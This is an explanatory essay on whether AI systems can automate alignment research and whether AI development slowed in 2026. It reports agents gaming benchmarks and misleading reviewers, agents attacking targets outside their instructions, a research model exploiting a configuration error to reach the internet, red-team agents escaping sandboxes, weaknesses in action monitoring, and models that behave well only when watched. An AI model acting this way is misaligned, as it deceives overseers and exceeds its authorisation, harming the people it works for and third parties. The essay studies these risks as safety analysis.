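Opus 4.8 was far more capable than the small models it repaired, but the plan depends on today's models aligning their successors. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. Opus was slightly more capable, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Sonnet's 156. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method.

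It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This part of the study is closest to the actual plan, and it is encouraging. But a two-point gap is only about six weeks of progress at the index's recent pace, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. The audit also measured only the faults Sonnet was trying to fix, while Anthropic's own training has to address many others.

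### Agents and experienced researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then turned each idea into code and trained the model with it three times.

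The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though an idea scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark.

The comparison favours the agents, because they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not. Each agent result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

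The study gives better evidence about cost. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. That is less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for an eight-hour day, at $150 an hour.

Human guidance made no measurable difference when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. This doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because every agent began by reading published research. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were also much the same, since both trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the pressure.

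### Cheating and harder problems

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

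Those figures cover only the cheating the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could interfere with the scoring or report only its best runs, and the damage would be greater if its method then went into a widely used model.

The study also left out the faults that are hardest to find. The agents have no score to improve when a fault has no benchmark, and some faults may be too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to have written one. The researchers did not test whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through.

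More alignment work could be put into this form. For example, a developer might score ways of filtering training data by how much misbehaviour they prevent for each document removed. But some faults appear only after days of work. Five agents can make 150 half-hour attempts in two days, while 150 three-day attempts would take them three months. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment might keep improving but more slowly than capability.

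### Research that nobody can check cheaply

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about the step after the experiments, when someone has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent involved is trying to help.

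Their argument rests on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in consistent ways. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to judge, because people agree on the answer even if they can't define a bus. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a model with real power is much harder. Nobody can safely test this directly, so researchers have to decide how much to infer from proxy tests.

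Training agents on human approval doesn't correct the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model. If agents invent their own measures of alignment, one flawed measure could distort the results of every later study that uses it.

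People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on correcting its errors this way, because the experiment that exposes an error might be the release of a dangerous model. Their argument, like Wentworth's, is decisive only for a model that can do irreversible harm.

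### How sound results can add up to a wrong answer

An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose a developer runs five tests for a hidden fault, and each test misses the fault 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 20%, no better than with one test.

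Even a small shared weakness can greatly raise the chance that every test misses a fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five tests rely on the same false assumption and so miss the fault, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each test can still have an overall miss rate of 20%, but the chance that all five miss the fault is now about 5%, more than 150 times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding five more tests of the same kind would hardly lower that chance.

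The error carries over into the safety assessment. Five clean test reports would look the same whether the tests were independent or failed together. If the developer initially gave the model a 50% chance of having the fault, those reports would lower that estimate to about 1 in 3,100 if the tests were independent, but only to 1 in 6 if they failed together.

AI researchers are likely to share weaknesses, because many of them are copies of one model. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation. The similarity did no harm there, because a benchmark scored every method. But if agents were producing evidence that a model is safe, a hundred studies this similar might provide little more evidence than one.

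Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers sometimes do for other safety-critical systems. Developers could also rely on a few important studies, which would be easier to compare. But if an agent chooses the studies, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Experimental and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people judge the results, to show which kinds iteration can help with. Some research has a number to improve, such as a sycophancy score. Experimental research raises less precise questions, such as what a surprising result means, but researchers can test their answers with more experiments. In conceptual research, people have to judge the results before any test is possible, so they can only use thought and argument.

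The August study is an example of research that tries to improve a numerical score. Much other alignment research is experimental. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work because the experiments run at computer speed, they often need less computing power than capability experiments, and researchers have much better access to what they are studying than biologists or neuroscientists do.

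Conceptual alignment research includes identifying dangers that haven't appeared yet, planning an overall strategy and making the case that a system is safe. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and futurism, where people have a poor record of settling disagreements. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose standards an AI doing this research should meet. Reviewers also have less reason to trust an AI than a human colleague. If a colleague is honest, they only have to catch innocent mistakes, but they may not know whether an AI is honest.

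Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could help people judge conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests, in which non-experts judge work that experts have already assessed.

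These experiments would show which kinds of help work, but only on questions with known answers or mistakes that somebody thought to plant. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much conceptual work remains. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the best human ones won't need major conceptual advances. He compares this to building an AI physicist without first doing a lot of new physics. But he accepts that showing such a system to be safe is partly a conceptual task, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is the task people are most likely to get wrong.

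### Is a useful researcher already dangerous?

Filan put the circularity objection to Leike in 2023. An AI system that can solve alignment has to be creative, make plans, and understand how AI systems go wrong, and a system with those abilities already sounds dangerous. Filan asked what would be left for such a system to solve if developers could make it safe.

Leike answered that the first AI researcher would be easier to align than its successors. It would work on a narrow range of tasks at roughly human level, while a superintelligence would think faster, do far more kinds of work and need much stronger guarantees. He also thought nobody could know in advance which abilities would come first. Developers could measure how well a model deceives people or copies itself outside the company, and compare that with how much it helps with research.

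Leike didn't think the AI researcher would need long-term goals either. People could give it short tasks and combine the results. Filan objected that even a short task, such as deciding what to do after an experiment, requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that people could include that context in the instructions and reward suggestions that looked promising, without waiting years to see whether they worked. This avoids training the model on long projects, but it relies on people to recognise good suggestions, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt they can.

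Leike also pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't have to compete with commercial products. A company can accept a slower or weaker system if it is safer, because the alternative is to hire more people.

Carlsmith adds that aligning a human-level AI researcher is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could also align the researcher. He expects that any AI system able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best people. If so, AI systems will be able to help by the time they become dangerous. But the objection is that any system able to do this research is already dangerous. If both claims are true, AI systems become able to help and able to escape at the same time, and there is no safe period in which to use their help.

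The evidence from 2026 counts against the objection for work that can be scored, since Opus 4.8 found useful training methods without being able to take over the world. The objection is more convincing for a system that can direct a whole research programme and defend its conclusions to experts, because it would need much of the planning and persuasion skill that could make it dangerous. Carlsmith notes that even such a system wouldn't have to work unsupervised. But Cotra sees a trade-off, because checking everything slows the research down, while no longer checking may give the AI systems the power to take over.

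### Which field gains more from AI labour?

Capability research is easier to score than alignment research, so AI systems are likely to get better at it first. If people still had to do 10% of capability work and 40% of alignment work, AI help could make capability research up to ten times as fast, but alignment research at most two and a half times as fast. Leike expected the wider AI field to automate the design and running of experiments. He saw automating the rest of alignment research, such as choosing which questions to study, as his own team's job.

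He also had a reason to expect the opposite. Far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, so adding the same amount of labour to both makes a bigger difference to alignment. If a company had 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 capability researchers, and gave each group AI labour equal to 1,000 people, alignment labour would grow to 11 times its original size and capability labour to 1.5 times.

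That argument depends on the company dividing the labour equally. Cotra imagines a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people, but with only the equivalent of 100 working on safety. With the same starting staff, alignment labour would double while capability labour grew about 50-fold. She thinks the plan is more likely to fail this way than because alignment proves too hard, misaligned models refuse to help, or anything else goes wrong.

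She is less worried about whether the models will be good at the work. A large part of safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and AI was already speeding up her friends' work on it a lot in 2025. She expects models to help less with subjects like moral philosophy and policy design, where feedback is slower. But by the time AI systems can do most AI research, companies could also have those systems work on improving the areas where they are weak.

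### Redirecting the labour in time

Cotra thinks only about a year could pass between AI systems automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that people can't control. During that time, each AI company would be under great pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. When she gave the interview, none of them had said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety work.

A law could set a minimum share for safety research, but Cotra doubts that regulators could enforce it. They would need enough technical knowledge to decide, team by team, which work counts. Companies could agree on a share among themselves, though that might break competition law.

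She would prefer companies to steadily increase the share of their AI labour that goes to safety as their models improve, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. A company that starts at 0.1% and doubles the share every month needs nine months to reach half. If the critical period lasts twelve months, three-quarters of it will have passed by then. Adding more agents also can't speed up some research, because each new idea depends on the one before.

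Cotra would also like the critical period to last ten years or more instead of one. She prefers slow progress to a complete stop followed by a jump, partly because slightly better models could do more of the protective work. In the meantime, she wants companies to report how much of their human and AI labour goes to safety and how much to capabilities, so that outsiders can see whether the shift has begun.

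## Does alignment falling behind slow capabilities down?

The most dangerous outcome, in which alignment stalls while capabilities keep improving, would be much less likely if poor alignment also slowed capabilities down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects this to happen for a while. He wrote on 30 November 2026 that in the immediate term "the limiters on progress will be around monitorability and alignment" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Customers might refuse to pay for a model they can't trust, or developers and governments might hold models back. Both pressures had some effect in 2026, but they delayed the leading companies by only weeks, while time horizons were doubling about every four months.

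### What a badly behaved model is worth

A company that uses an AI agent wants finished work. If the agent cheats on its tests, stops halfway or does things nobody asked for, someone has to check the work and repair the damage. Suppose an agent saves its owner $100 on each task it does properly. In a share q of tasks it exceeds its instructions, and each of those costs $1,000 to put right. The average value of a task is

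value = 100 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q

If q is 5%, a task is worth $45 on average, and if q is about 9%, it is worth nothing. Cutting q from 5% to 1% raises the value to $89. Making the agent 10% more useful when it behaves, with q still at 5%, raises the value only to $54.50. In this example, the developer gains far more from fixing the agent's behaviour than from improving its abilities.

Such repairs become more valuable as tasks get longer. If an agent exceeds its instructions about once per 100 hours' worth of human work, it has an 85% chance of finishing a 16-hour task without doing so, but only a 19% chance for a month-long one. To bring that back to 85%, the developer would have to cut the rate to about once per 1,000 hours. Each time tasks double in length, the fault rate has to halve to keep the same share of tasks free of faults. On OpenAI's coding tasks, severe misbehaviour fell by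 about half between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which would make up for one doubling.

OpenAI already advertises alignment as a reason to buy. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with more confidence. It cites a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test itself, for a fault it already knew about. Astra still sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions in the AI Security Institute's simulations, so OpenAI has only partly fixed the fault.

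The next model is a clearer example of how a safety problem can also be a product defect. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers would have noticed both faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

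### Faults that customers don't notice

Rare faults have much less effect on sales. If a model does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks, a customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1% chance of being affected each year. The developer handles enough tasks across all its customers to encounter the fault repeatedly, but its monitors have to recognise it. Customers also have nothing to complain about if a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being watched, or if it hides a flaw in the code that will train its successor.

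Other faults mainly hurt people who aren't customers. An agent might do exactly what its owner wanted while damaging someone else's network, and the owner would have little reason to switch to another model. Bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation can penalise the developer for such harm, but only once someone discovers it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

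Visible faults don't always lead to better alignment either, because people can often work around them. Greenblatt lost a lot of productivity to agents that left tasks unfinished, but the software he built around them mostly made up for it. Similarly, developers can add a monitor that blocks forbidden actions instead of training the model not to attempt them. This makes the product safer to use and lets sales continue. But the next model may still be inclined to attempt those actions and be better at avoiding the monitor.

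### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI first paused internal use of its long-running research model, and restored limited access before July. On 18 August it announced a larger pause, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Its biggest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. The pause did not keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long, as OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

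Anthropic took similar steps that summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on 1 October, but with internet access cut off.

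During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and found no easy way out that an agent could have used while hiding from its monitors. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

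On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November until January at the earliest. This latest delay did not follow an incident, and Amodei called it proactive (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research.

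La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. The delay applied only to pretraining, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. So at the start of December, Anthropic's pretraining was still on hold, while OpenAI had resumed training its best models two months earlier.

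### How much progress a pause costs

If the time horizon doubles every four months, or about 122 days, and all progress stops for d days, the growth forgone is

growth forgone = 2^(d / 122) − 1

| Delay | Effect if all progress stops |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 6% growth forgone |
| 14 days (OpenAI, August) | 8% growth forgone |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic, from November) | 27% growth forgone |
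| 1 year | horizon 8 times shorter than it would have been |
| 2 years | horizon 64 times shorter than it would have been |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 15% of growth. That is far too little to show up in METR's measurements, because the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 11 times the lower end.

These percentages are probably too high, because a pause in training doesn't stop research. Staff can analyse earlier results, run small experiments and prepare the next training run. If half of Anthropic's progress continues during its six-week delay, the lost growth falls from 27% to 13%. The company may later recover some of this growth, since a training run that starts in January can use methods that weren't ready in November.

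OpenAI's next release did not suggest that capabilities had stalled. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI released it 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, despite a pause and a cancelled release in between.

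Amodei has asked for a much bigger slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. At four months per doubling, a delay of one to two years is equivalent to three to six doublings. When models would otherwise have reached a one-month horizon, a one-year delay would leave them at about 21 hours, and a two-year delay at about 2.6 hours.

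Gaining one year would take 26 two-week pauses. Amodei wants to slow progress rather than halt it, but the pace would still have to drop a great deal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Delaying that point by a year would mean halving the pace if it is 12 months away at the current pace, or cutting the pace to a third if it is six months away. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 slowed progress nearly that much.

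### Why one company can't slow the field

When one company pauses, its rivals can continue. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead and stops for six, while its nearest rival keeps going at the same speed. After two months the rival catches up, and from then on the best model in the world improves as fast as before. The field therefore loses at most

delay to the field = the smaller of the pause and the leader's lead

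A company with no lead can't delay the field at all by stopping alone, though it can lose its own place.

Anthropic's policy change fits this reasoning. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise in a new version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception makes sense for a single company, but it applies when the race is closest and the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic still chose to delay its next model in November, but a voluntary delay is easier to abandon than a commitment like the one it dropped in February.

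About 1,337 employees of leading AI developers, including several chief scientists and founders, have described the same problem. They signed a statement, reproduced by Clark in *Import AI 467*, that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI progress. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period (Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

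AI companies can agree to slow down more easily than they can know whether others have done so. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether rivals kept comparable standards. A formal agreement might also break competition law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei has proposed limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

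Investors may mind a slowdown less than AI companies fear. Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues, according to UA.News, that a slower race would suit these companies because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay. Other good news that day, including the company's addition to a major share index, may explain the rise, but the delay evidently did not scare investors away. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has more to lose from a slowdown, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs one.

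Anthropic's strategy also works against a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them. He acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the strategy also draws competitors into a race to superintelligence, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. A six-week delay has to be weighed against how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals during the rest of the year.

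### What governments could add

A government could stop rival developers within its own borders, but as of December 2026 the US government had refused to. President Trump was sceptical of the September calls for a slowdown, and on 29 September the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. That day he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and noted growing calls for new restrictions on AI development.

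Amodei's proposed legislation would link capabilities to alignment directly. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability unless its safeguards were strong enough. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Even if that wait stopped all progress, which it wouldn't, it would prevent growth of only 41% to 67% per model. Blocking a model could cause a far longer delay.

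OpenAI proposes similar thresholds without specifying what the government's role would be. To pass the first one, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is based on the probability p that a model gave to each word that actually came next in a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' results, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Perplexity may also fail to reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI therefore wants to use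 perplexity alongside other evaluations.

Such rules could stall capabilities when alignment stalls, provided that the regulator could recognise that alignment had stalled. A model that passed its alignment tests only because it detected that it was being tested would get through the checkpoint.

### Is this a stalling point?

Poor alignment could keep developers from selling some capabilities. If they can't stop agents from exceeding their instructions on long tasks, few customers will let one work alone for a month. But developers can still use those agents themselves, under close supervision, and AI research may be valuable enough to justify the trouble. In the earlier example, an agent that saved $1,000 per task instead of $100 would be worth using until it exceeded its instructions in half its tasks. So the models that speed up capability research most may be useful to their developers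 well before they are fit to sell.

The delays of 2026 were too short to count as a stall. OpenAI's two training pauses took up about 7% of its year, and both followed misbehaviour that someone had caught. If alignment had stalled because of hidden faults, OpenAI would have had no such warning and its customers would have had no reason to complain. In that case, only a precautionary delay like Anthropic's could have held capabilities back, and it would have had to last far longer than six weeks. Binding limits on training could impose a delay that long. An accident serious enough to change government policy could too, but only after the harm had been done.
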